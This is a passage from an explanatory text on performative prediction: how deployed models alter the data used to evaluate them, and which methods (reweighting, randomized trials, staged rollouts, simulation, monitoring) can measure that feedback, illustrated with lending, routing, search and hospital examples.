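In the loan example, the candidate 0.4 predicts that a salaried applicant has a 90% chance of repaying. Its loss on her is 0.01 if she repays and 0.81 if she defaults, so L_z for this candidate is the difference, 0.8, which equals 2θ₁. The bound becomes 2θ₁ × |ε| × |θ₁ − θ₀|. The gap in that example is exactly this size, so only the gap's direction remains unknown. The table gives the resulting ranges when the incumbent is 0, which has a deployed loss of 0.25.

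| Candidate | Shadow score | Deployed loss if ε is within ±0.25 | Deployed loss if ε is within ±0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.215 to 0.225 | 0.219 to 0.221 |
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.19 to 0.23 | 0.206 to 0.214 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.17 to 0.33 | 0.234 to 0.266 |

If ε could be between −0.25 and +0.25, the bank cannot rank 0.2 and 0.4, because their ranges overlap. If the bank knows ε is within ±0.05, the ranges don't overlap and 0.2 is better.

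Even with the wider range for ε, the candidate 0.2 has a deployed loss of at most 0.23, so the bank can be sure it will beat the incumbent. A cautious bank might prefer 0.1, which has a slightly worse shadow score but a lower worst-case loss. Doubling the candidate makes its range four times as wide here, because L_z and the distance both double.

The shadow log does not supply the range for ε. Without that range, the bank knows only that repayment rates lie between 0 and 100%, which puts the deployed loss of 0.4 anywhere between 0.01 and 0.81. *Parameter-Free Algorithms for Performative Regret Minimization under Decision-Dependent Distributions* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) explains that ε is difficult to measure in advance because it describes how the data respond across all possible models. If the bank guesses too low a value for ε, it will get a narrow range that may not contain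 the true loss.

### Ruling out models after a few deployments

Each time a company deploys a model, it gets a new log on which it can score every other model. Jagadeesan and colleagues use each deployment to calculate lower and upper limits on the loss each model would have if deployed, and keep the tightest limits found so far. A model whose lower limit is above another model's upper limit cannot be optimal, so the company never needs to deploy it.

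Suppose the bank is considering all models from −0.5 to 0.5 and knows that ε is between −0.25 and 0.25. From the log of the incumbent, model 0, it can calculate that model 0.133 would have a deployed loss of at most 0.223. Every model below about 0.07 would have a higher loss than that even in the best case, so the bank can rule out more than half of its options from one log.

Of the remaining models, 0.4 has the lowest possible loss, 0.17, so the bank might try it next. If ε is +0.25, the bank observes a loss of 0.17. It already knows from the first log that no other model could do as well, so the search is over. If ε is −0.25, the bank observes a loss of 0.33, and the two logs together rule out every model except 0.133. In both cases, the search ends this quickly because ε is at an edge of its range. With a value in the middle, several models would remain.

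If the bank is unlucky, it has to use a model with a loss of 0.33 during the search until it has enough data. Jagadeesan and colleagues define performative regret as the total difference, over all deployments, between each model's deployed loss and that of the optimal model. Farina and Perdomo instead define regret by comparing models on the same recorded cases.

If predictions don't affect the data, one log is enough to compare every model, apart from sampling error. With stronger feedback, each log is informative only about models similar to the one that produced it, and the company needs more deployments to evaluate the rest.

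The method can require an impractical number of deployments. In the worst case, halving the guaranteed distance from the lowest possible loss takes about eight times as many deployments for a model with one parameter, and about 4,000 times as many for a model with ten. The method also needs values for ε and L_z before it starts. Jagadeesan and colleagues did not test it experimentally. Park and colleagues tested it on simulated problems and found that it was inefficient and had high regret. They propose a search that needs neither value and did better in their experiments. However, the guarantee for its result still depends on ε, so a bank that doesn't know ε could run the search but couldn't calculate how close the result was to the optimal model.

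Knowing the form of the response can save many deployments. Jagadeesan and colleagues give a faster method for data that shift linearly with the model's parameters. In *Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction* (2024), the data depend on the model only through a single number, so the regret does not grow with the number of parameters. Assuming the wrong form causes an error that more data cannot remove. But Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe work by Lin and Zrnic (2024) showing that when data are scarce, a method that assumes a slightly wrong form can beat one that assumes no form.

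### Reweighting logged decisions

Past decisions can reveal some of the feedback if the incumbent did not always treat similar people in the same way. Off-policy evaluation uses this variation to estimate how a candidate would do. It gives more weight to logged decisions that the candidate would make more often than the incumbent did, and less weight to those it would make less often. The weight is

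weight = candidate's chance of making the decision / incumbent's chance of making it

Suppose 1,000 applicants have identical records. The incumbent offered a low interest rate to 80% of them and a high rate to 20%, choosing at random. The candidate would offer the high rate to 60%.

| Rate offered | Applicants | Repaid | Weight | Weighted repayments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 800 | 720 | 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 | 360 |
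| High | 200 | 140 | 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 | 420 |
| Total | 1,000 | 860 | – | 780 |

In the log, 86% of applicants repaid, and a shadow test would score the candidate against those repayments. Reweighting the log gives an estimated repayment rate of 78% under the candidate, because more people would pay the high interest rate and fewer of them could afford it. A shadow score leaves out this effect of the interest rate, which is part of the feedback from deployment.

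The method works only if the incumbent sometimes made the decisions that the candidate would make. If the incumbent had offered the high rate to only 10 of the 1,000 applicants, each of those 10 would have a weight of 60, and the estimate's standard error would rise from two percentage points to about nine. If it had never offered the high rate, the calculation would divide by zero. The bank must also record the probability of each decision at the time.

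Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that, even without random decisions, data can reveal the effect of predictions when the acting model gives only a few distinct outputs. For example, if a school labels pupils "at risk" or "not at risk" and tutors only the first group, comparing pupils on either side of the cut-off shows the effect of tutoring, but only for pupils near the cut-off.

Online platforms often use reweighting because their logs contain reactions only to the items they showed. *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026) lists it as a standard correction for this gap, along with "doubly robust" methods. These add a model that predicts the outcome of each decision, and they give a sound estimate if either that model or the recorded chances are right. The paper also warns that a new policy can change how viewers and video makers behave, and presents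 a simulated platform for studying such changes.

Reweighting corrects for how often the incumbent made each decision. It assumes that a person's response to a decision does not depend on how many other people get the same decision. This assumption is reasonable if one borrower's interest rate has no effect on another's ability to repay, but it fails for the two roads from the suburb to the town. Suppose a router sends 200 of the 2,000 cars, chosen at random each morning, to road B. B takes 17 minutes and A takes 28. A candidate router would send 90% of the cars to B. Reweighting predicts an average of 0.9 × 17 + 0.1 × 28 = 18.1 minutes, but the average is 30.9 minutes when 1,800 cars take B.

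Even though the log is random, the estimate is wrong by almost 13 minutes because every recorded trip on B took place when the road had only 200 cars on it. Reweighting those trips cannot make up for the lack of data from a crowded road.

*Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence* (2026) describes the same problem in online advertising. A platform that wants to raise the minimum price in its auctions can replay old auctions to estimate the extra revenue. But advertisers have limited budgets. If they pay more in the morning, some may run out of money by the afternoon, leaving fewer bidders in the later auctions. The old logs do not contain those auctions, so the paper recommends live experiments designed to include such effects.

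An analyst can account for people's effects on one another by assuming who affects whom. *Off-policy causal estimation in networks* (2026) concludes that useful estimates require such an assumption, and shows how a wrong one biases the result. For example, if analysts of a vaccine trial assume that infection spreads only within households, they will miss infections at school.

Data logged under a single policy may be enough to determine the total effect of a small change to that policy. *Evaluating Local Policies in Centralized Markets* (2025) proves that this is possible under certain assumptions about how a market works, and the total includes the effects participants have on one another. The paper's example is giving a subsidy to a slightly larger share of people. The result does not extend to large changes, such as moving 1,600 cars to another road.

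### Applicants the bank refused

The log can also lack the outcomes that a candidate's score depends on. Kehrenberg and colleagues use the example of a bank that grants a loan only if the predicted risk of default is below a threshold. If the bank refuses an applicant, it never finds out whether she would have repaid.

Suppose the incumbent approves 700 of 1,000 applicants, and 630 of them repay. A candidate would also approve 700, made up of 600 the incumbent approved and 100 it refused. The log shows that 560 of the 600 repaid, but has no repayment record for the other 100.

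| Repayments among the 100 refused applicants | Candidate's total repayments | Candidate's repayment rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 560 | 80% |
| 70 | 630 | 90% |
| 100 | 660 | 94% |

The incumbent's repayment rate is 90%, so the candidate is better only if more than 70 of the 100 would repay. Logging ten times as many applicants would not narrow the range, because the bank would also have refused ten times as many of the people whose repayment it needs to know about.

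The width of the range is the share of the candidate's approvals that the incumbent refused, here 100 out of 700. If the incumbent had refused only seven of those 700, the range would be one percentage point wide. As with the bound on the gap, a candidate is easier to judge when it makes nearly the same decisions as the incumbent.

A bank cannot avoid the problem by scoring the candidate only on the 600 applicants whom both models approve. Their repayment rate is 93%, higher than the incumbent's, because it excludes the 100 riskier applicants whom only the incumbent approves. It also excludes the 100 whom only the candidate approves, whose repayment is unknown. Any candidate that refuses some of the incumbent's worst borrowers would look good on this test, regardless of whom it approved instead.

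The bank can also use approved applicants with similar records to predict whether refused applicants would have repaid. If loan officers made the decisions, they may have approved some people with weak records because of something they learned in an interview. Those people would probably repay more often than refused applicants with similar records. If a model made the decisions with a strict threshold, no approved applicant has as high a predicted risk as the refused ones, and the bank has to assume that the pattern below the threshold continues above it. Reweighting cannot help either, because the model's chance of approving the refused applicants was zero.

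### Samples that predictions have altered

A company can learn how people react to a model by trying it on some customers before releasing it to everyone, but those reactions also change the training data. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) examine how well a model trained on such a sample will do in the wider population. One of their examples is a navigation company that tries a model on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area.

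They prove an upper limit on the model's excess risk, which is how much higher its loss is than that of the best available model. Part of the limit shrinks as the sample grows. Another part depends on m/n, where n is the number of people in the sample and m is the largest number whose data change in any round of retraining. The limit approaches zero only if the share of people who react does too, so collecting more data is not enough if 3% of the sample always react.

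Rodemann and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. An employment office that gives more of its clients job training has fewer records of what happens to people without it, so its data become a less reliable guide to new clients. This result limits what the office can guarantee about its model, but the model may do much better than the guarantee.

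In the worst case, the people in the sample act in ways that make the predictions come true, while everyone else does the opposite. For example, San Francisco drivers might follow the app so closely that its forecasts look excellent, while drivers elsewhere might react in ways that make the same forecasts wrong. The company would see only the good results until it released the model more widely.

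Each round of retraining on altered data loosens the limit, which can grow exponentially if the data change enough in response to the model. The first model, trained before anyone reacted, therefore has the best guarantee. The altered samples still show how many people react, so Rodemann and colleagues recommend keeping the first model and using those samples to estimate how far the population will shift when the company deploys it.

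The researchers illustrate the limits with German employment records. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had at least one change in their records within 14 days. Treating these changes as reactions to predictions, the researchers calculated with 95% confidence that a retrained model's loss in the population would exceed its training loss by at most 0.3. Sampling error accounted for 0.01 of this bound and the changed records for the other 0.29. This bound is wide, since a model that predicts 50% for everybody has a loss of about 0.69 on the same scale.

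The records do not include any predictions that job centres used, so the researchers present the figures as an illustration. They also simulated giving training to the people with the highest predicted risk, assuming that the training always led to a job. The guarantee became weaker as the share of people trained rose from 1% to 50%.

To apply the theory, a company has to tell which records changed because of its predictions and which would have changed anyway. It also has to assume that people outside the sample will react at the same rate as those in it. With 1,816 reactions among 60,147 people, the calculation puts the rate in the population below about 3.1%. But reactions may depend on how widely the company uses its model. If job seekers compete for a fixed number of vacancies, training 3% of them could help nearly everyone trained, while training half might mostly change who gets the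 jobs.

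## Experiments that measure the feedback

The bank in the loan example could not learn the strength of its feedback, ε, from its records because it had acted on only one model. It could learn a lot from a small trial. Under the incumbent 0, 70% of applicants with a salary repay. Suppose the bank instead uses the candidate 0.4 to set the terms for 100 such applicants. About 80 will repay if ε is +0.25 and about 60 if it is −0.25, and chance will typically move either number by only four or five.

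### Random predictions

*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) describes a test of this kind that an institution can run before it trains a model. For each case, the institution tosses a coin to pick one of two predictions, acts on it and records the outcome. If the outcomes of the two groups differ by more than chance would produce, the predictions affect them. The choice has to be random. If a loan officer chose the predictions, the applicants she expected to default would default more often even if her opinion had no effect on them.

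Suppose the chance of a yes-or-no outcome is α₀ after one prediction and α₁ after the other. The number of cases needed in each group is then

N = 3.84 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

where 3.84 is the threshold of a chi-squared test at the 5% significance level. To detect a rise in repayment from 70% to 80%, the formula gives 144 applicants per group. For a rise from 70% to 71%, it gives about 16,000. These figures are minimums, because a test of exactly this size finds a real effect only about half the time. An 80% chance of finding it takes about twice as many applicants.

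Gower-Winter and Krempl also tried the test on logs from an online fashion shop that had randomly placed recommended items on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. The test detected an effect of position in the full set of men's data but not in the women's. The men's effect was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000 recommendations.

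Opposite effects can cancel out. If ε is +0.25, the model 0.4 raises repayment among applicants with a salary and lowers it by the same amount among the others. If half the applicants had a salary, a bank that assigned applicants to the two models at random and compared only the overall repayment rates would see no difference. The test also measures only outcomes, so it would miss a model's effect on who applies. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) tests for some of these effects by dividing the range of a feature into bands, fixing the prediction in each band, and checking whether more cases then turn up in some bands than in others.

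### Small random changes to live predictions

A coin toss gives half of all applicants a prediction that the bank's own experts would reject. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) proposes a method that changes predictions only slightly. Its example is a search engine that has learned that results with many clicks tend to be news. If the search engine features the results it predicts to be news, they get more clicks, which raises the next prediction.

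Each day, the system calculates its predictions, adds a small random amount to each one and acts on the result. The next day, engineers check whether the cases that received a positive amount now have higher predictions than those that received a negative one. The random amounts are unrelated to anything else, so they can affect the new predictions only through the response to the old ones. Engineers don't need to know how that response comes about, which helps in a large company where many models use one another's output.

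In the simplest case, raising today's prediction by one unit raises tomorrow's by β units. Engineers estimate β by regressing tomorrow's predictions on the added noise, with a standard error of about

s / (σ√n)

where s is the standard deviation of tomorrow's predictions, σ is that of the noise and n is the number of predictions. If s is 1 and σ is 0.1, then 100,000 predictions give a standard error of about 0.03. Halving the noise would take four times as many predictions for the same precision. Engineers can improve the estimate by first subtracting whatever today's original prediction already explains about tomorrow's. If that reduces s to 0.3, the standard error falls to about 0.01.

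Feedback may also depend on the level of the prediction, for instance if the search engine features only results above a cut-off. Wager and colleagues allow for this by fitting a curve. The curve shows how feedback differs between levels of prediction, but does not reveal any boost that all predictions receive equally. They assume that the feedback depends only on the previous prediction and is added to what the model would have predicted without it.

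Engineers learn little about crowding when a router adds random minutes to each driver's forecast. Some drivers move to road B and others move away from it, so the total number on B hardly changes. The experiment shows how a forecast affects the driver who receives it, but not what happens when every driver's forecast changes in the same direction.

The pilot study by Wager and colleagues used a classifier from a working search engine, but the researchers simulated the feedback. They took about 100,000 historical records, fitted the model on half, and added feedback to the rest using half a dozen rules. Over five simulated periods, their method recovered the rough shape of the feedback, including an expected jump at the cut-off, even though the rules violated its assumption that feedback is additive. The result is encouraging, but it does not show how much feedback the live search engine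 had.

### How far a search engine can move clicks

A company may also want to know how far its choices can move people's behaviour, whatever they do to its model's loss. *Performative Power* (2022) defines a measure of this:

performative power = the largest average distance between z(u) and z_f(u), over all actions f

z(u) describes what person u does now, and z_f(u) describes what she would do if the company took action f instead. Testing one action gives a lower limit on how much the company can change people's behavior, because some other action might change it more.

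In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured such a limit for online search. Their work relates to an antitrust case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping comparison service. Google had moved rival services down its search results and displayed its own in prominent boxes.

The researchers had no access to Google's ranking software, so they wrote a Chrome extension. When one of their 85 participants entered a search, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds and chose at random whether to leave it alone or change it. It could swap two of the top three results, hide the advertisements and shopping boxes, or do both. If a participant repeated a search, the extension showed the same arrangement so that she would not notice the change. The researchers also discarded each person's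 first four days of data, when she might have been conscious of taking part. Over five months they collected 45,625 usable clicks, nearly all on Google.

| Change to the page | Clicks lost by the first result |
|---|---|
| Moved down one place | 44% |
| Moved down two places | More than 50% |
| Shopping boxes added | 23% |
| Advertisements and boxes added | 44% |
| Moved down one place, boxes added | 53% |
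| Moved down one place, advertisements and boxes added | 66% |

The last four rows cover only searches where Google would have shown a shopping box, about 3% of the total. The extension never added anything to a page, so the researchers estimated the effect of the boxes by comparing pages that kept them with pages where the extension hid them.

Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore describe all the rankings they tried as close to performatively stable. If a search engine showed people almost any of these orders and judged it by clicks, the results would appear to support that order. Google's order was still the best of them, because its first result drew more clicks in the top position than the other results did there.

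Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show how a regulator could use such figures. Suppose 80% of a shopping site's search traffic comes from Google, and 70% of that arrives while the site is among the top two results. Suppose also that demotion and boxes remove 53% of those clicks, which is less than the 66% measured for the first position. Google can then influence about 30% of the site's search traffic.

Randomizing the order of search results can correct estimates of how much position matters, because in ordinary logs better results also tend to rank higher. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) reports on a marketplace for hiring professionals that randomized its search results for an extended period at a tolerable cost. Position mattered much less than the company had estimated from its earlier non-randomized data. The effect may also differ for software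 that searches on people's behalf. *CITECHOICE* (2026) swapped the positions of documents given to AI search agents to test whether position affected citations. In 50 pairs where one document was in first place, being first raised the chance of a citation by 16 percentage points, but in 56 other pairs held back for confirmation, position had almost no effect.

The browser experiment measures immediate reactions. Its design assumes that rearranging the results of one search does not change how a person behaves in the next. That is reasonable for small changes, but people might leave a search engine whose results were worse every day. The European Commission had to stop a similar test on Bing after one week because of how users reacted to the poorer results. The browser experiment's participants were people the researchers had contacted personally, so they may not represent all Google users.

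### A/B tests when people affect one another

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns some users to the current system and others to the candidate, then compares their results. The comparison is fair if each person's outcome depends only on their own assignment. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a class of problems that meet this condition because a prediction changes only the outcome of the case it is about. They note that car navigation does not straightforwardly belong to this class.

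Suppose the company with the 1,600 routers gives the new recommendations to a random 160 of its users. Road B then carries 360 cars and takes 18.6 minutes, while A takes 26.4, so the test shows a saving of 7.8 minutes. After full deployment, the drivers lose five minutes instead, because B is now crowded. The test also shortens the comparison group's drive by 1.6 minutes, because the 160 drivers have left A, so that group's drive time is no longer what it would be without the router.

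A test can also overstate an effect when one group gains at the other's expense. For example, a booking site might have 100 hotel rooms, all of which would sell anyway. A better search tool helps its users find rooms sooner, so they book 60 and the comparison group books 40. The tool appears to raise bookings by half, but if everyone had it, the site would still sell 100 rooms.

### Models that train on each other's data

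*A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models* (Jeunen, 2023) points out that two models in a test can contaminate each other's training data even when their users never interact. Companies often pool all users' clicks and retrain both models on them, so each model learns from the other's decisions.

Jeunen demonstrated the problem with an artificial recommendation task that had 11 items, whose chances of a click ranged from 5% to 15%. Two "greedy" methods always showed the item with the best estimated click rate. A third did the same but chose at random 5% of the time. A fourth, Thompson sampling, gave items with uncertain click rates more chances to be shown, and a fifth, UCB, used an optimistic estimate of each item's click rate. All five made two million decisions, and Jeunen repeated the simulation 20 times.

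When the methods shared their data, the greedy ones and UCB did very well, and the method that sometimes chose at random came last. When each method learned only from its own decisions, Thompson sampling did best and the method that sometimes chose at random came second. If a good item happens to do poorly when a greedy method shows it, the method may never show it again. With shared data, the greedy method can learn from the other methods' experiments without running any of its own.

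A company that deployed the winner of the shared test would switch off the methods that had supplied this data. Separating the training data avoids the problem only if the models don't use features that the company keeps updating with everyone's clicks, and it leaves each model with less to learn from. Jeunen believes that sharing training data is widespread, but his evidence comes from a deliberately simple simulation, and he says research has not yet established how much it distorts real tests.

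### Randomising regions and time periods

If people within a town affect one another, a company can assign whole towns to the candidate or the incumbent. Each town with the candidate then has the traffic the candidate produces there. Rodemann and colleagues imagine the German employment service testing a model at selected job centres, either all in Bavaria or chosen at random across the country. Random selection is safer, since jobs may be easier to find in Bavaria whatever model its centres use.

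The disadvantage is lower precision. Suppose a company tracks 1,000 drivers in each of 20 towns, and 5% of the variation in travel times comes from differences between towns. The 20,000 drivers then provide only about as much information as 390 independent drivers would. Tracking ten times as many drivers in the same towns raises that number only to about 400. The company needs more towns, but some countries have few that are large enough.

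Effects can also cross the boundary between regions. Randomising which German suburbs get price-following charging for electric cars would show whether it overloads local transformers, but not how a national fleet would change the wholesale price.

When there is only one region, a company can switch it between the two systems on randomly chosen days or weeks. In the two-road example, switching the whole fleet would reveal the five-minute loss within a few mornings. The method fails when the effects of one period carry over into the next. Suppose the data move a fifth of the way towards the current model's distribution each period, as in the earlier lending example. If the bank alternates between two models every period, it will eventually measure only 11% of the lasting difference between them. With blocks of five periods, it will measure about half of that difference in the last period of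 each block, and with blocks of ten, about 80%. If each period is a year, comparing just two ten-period blocks would take 20 years.

### Raising the fleet share in steps

Companies often release a system to 1% of users, then to 10%, and so on. Problems that affect each user separately scale up predictably. If the software crashes on one trip in 1,000 at a fleet share of 1%, it will probably crash at about that rate at 100%. Crowding changes with the fleet share, so companies have to measure it at several shares and extrapolate.

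The router example is nearly the best case for extrapolation, because each extra car adds exactly 0.01 minutes to the time on B. Suppose engineers switch 16 of the 1,600 cars for 30 mornings and 160 for another 30, and travel times vary by two minutes from morning to morning. They have about an 80% chance of detecting that B has slowed down. But if they extend the line to 1,600 cars, the forecast time on B has a standard error of 5.4 minutes, so they cannot tell whether full deployment would save time or lose it. With 160 and 800 cars instead, the standard error is 0.9 minutes. Useful forecasts therefore require steps large enough to expose many drivers to the slowdown.

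Extrapolation fails altogether if something changes abruptly between the last step and full deployment. The queue for Waymo's staff is an example. Suppose again that the staff can answer 40 requests a minute and every 100 cars produce five requests a minute during a power cut. The simplest queueing formula gives the average time to an answer as 1/(40 − r) minutes, where r is the number of requests a minute.

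| Cars | Requests per minute | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 2 seconds |
| 400 | 20 | 3 seconds |
| 600 | 30 | 6 seconds |
| 780 | 39 | 1 minute |
| 1,000 | 50 | Grows for as long as the power cut lasts |

Nothing in the first three rows looks alarming. Engineers who know how the queue works can calculate its limit or flood it with artificial requests, and both are safer than extrapolating from a curve. Engineers who haven't thought of the queue will do neither, and a stepwise release may not include a power cut that would draw their attention to it.

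People may also not respond to a system until it is widely used. Few applicants will study how to get approved by a lending model that decides 1% of loans, but advisers may sell help with this once the model decides most loans. If borrowers take years to adapt, a step that lasts a month will show little of their response, however many borrowers it includes.

If a company moves from 10% to 50% everywhere in December, it cannot separate the effect of the larger fleet from that of Christmas traffic. It can avoid this by assigning different shares to different towns at the same time. Releasing in steps also lets a company stop before everyone is affected, even when its forecasts fail.

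### Simulating how people respond

Some responses are too slow or too dangerous to wait for, so researchers simulate them. They assume a rule for how people react, estimate its parameters from data and calculate the effect of each candidate model. Zhang and colleagues give a procedure that fits such a rule and then searches for the best model under it. They claim that the results still hold if the rule is only slightly wrong.

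Simulations commonly assume that each person knows exactly how the system scores her and changes her record for as long as the benefit exceeds the cost, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe. Suppose a bank approves applicants with at least 60 points, approval is worth just over £1,000 to them, and each extra point costs £100. Everyone with 50 to 59 points buys her way up to 60, and nobody with 49 or fewer does. If the bank wants to approve only people who began with at least 60, it should set the threshold at 70, according to the simulation.

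If only half of the real applicants know the rule, the new threshold still keeps out everyone below 60. But it also refuses the half of those with 60 to 69 points who didn't know they had to improve their records, even though they were good enough from the start. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report similar findings by Jagadeesan and colleagues (2021), who showed that the best decision rules put an especially heavy burden on the people being judged when everyone is assumed to respond strategically. Jagadeesan and colleagues also found that stable models can disappear when even a small share of people do not respond strategically.

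The assumed response can matter more than anything else in the simulation, as Hirth's results with fixed and responsive electricity prices showed. Driving simulators have the same weakness because they rely on assumed rules for how other cars move. A small field trial can narrow the choice of rule, and a decision that is the same under every plausible rule is safer than one that depends on a single preferred rule.

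### Monitoring after deployment

Deployment produces the missing data, but treatment then alters the outcomes, as it did with the hospital alert. In *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024) studied this problem for a model that predicts readmission, where doctors can arrange a follow-up appointment for high-risk patients. They recommend defining accuracy separately for each treatment, as how often the model would be right if patients had a follow-up and how often it would be right if they did not.

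Randomising treatment measures its effect directly. Suppose the first hospital withheld the extra check from a random 40 of its 200 flagged patients each month. About 16 of the 40 (40%) would deteriorate, compared with 32 of the other 160 (20%). At the second hospital, where the alert was useless, both rates would be 20%. The two hospitals' ordinary records were identical, but two months of this experiment would probably distinguish them.

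A hospital that does not randomise treatment can reweight its records by each patient's chance of treatment, as the bank did with its interest rates. This works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Feng and colleagues note that reweighting is more likely to fail when the model is accurate, because doctors who trust it treat nearly everyone it flags.

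Several methods were compared in simulations where the model's accuracy dropped after 500 patients. Each method kept a running total of evidence against the model and raised an alarm when the total passed a limit. A naive method that ignored treatment was sometimes the fastest to raise an alarm and sometimes among the slowest. Its fast alarms were partly due to the apparent accuracy of the flags having already fallen at launch.

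Randomising sped up detection when the change affected patients who had a follow-up, because it put more patients in that group. When the change affected patients without a follow-up, ordinary records were faster, because most patients in them had none. The most powerful method checked whether the predicted risks were too extreme in any group of patients, and it worked about as well on ordinary records as on randomised ones. Feng and colleagues consider this method a reasonable choice for this model, provided the records include whatever guided the doctors' decisions. A hospital cannot verify that from the records themselves.

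### Exposing people to untested decisions

These experiments affect real people, often before anyone knows whether the decisions are good for them. The usual defense is that full deployment exposes everyone to the same decisions without measuring anything. This is persuasive when the company would otherwise deploy to everybody at once, because a trial on 10% of users exposes fewer people and may reveal harm in time to stop. The defense is weaker when the alternative is to keep an existing system that works.

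It also does not justify decisions that nobody would make outside an experiment. At the first hospital, withholding checks from 40 patients a month would cause about eight extra deteriorations a month. The hospital does not know this in advance, but it introduced the alert because it expected the checks to help. A two-month experiment would cause about 16 extra deteriorations, while wrongly switching the alert off would cause 40 every month. This difference could justify the experiment if the hospital were seriously considering switching the alert off, but not if it were merely curious.

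Experimenters can often reduce the harm from randomizing. If a hospital can't train all its wards at once, it can choose their order at random at launch, and no patient loses a check she would otherwise have had. A bank can randomize only near its cut-off, where its experts are least sure what to do, although it then learns little about other applicants. Drivers on road B have no say in a router test that fills their road, whereas the people in the browser experiment had agreed to take part.

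Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that deploying a model may be inappropriate when its effect is too subtle to detect without many costly or unethical experiments and no other method can detect it. This seems too strict as a general rule, because the effects that are hardest to detect are also the smallest for each person. But small effects add up in a large population. A model that raised the default rate by one percentage point among a million borrowers would cause 10,000 extra defaults, and a trial with 1,000 borrowers in each group would probably miss the increase.
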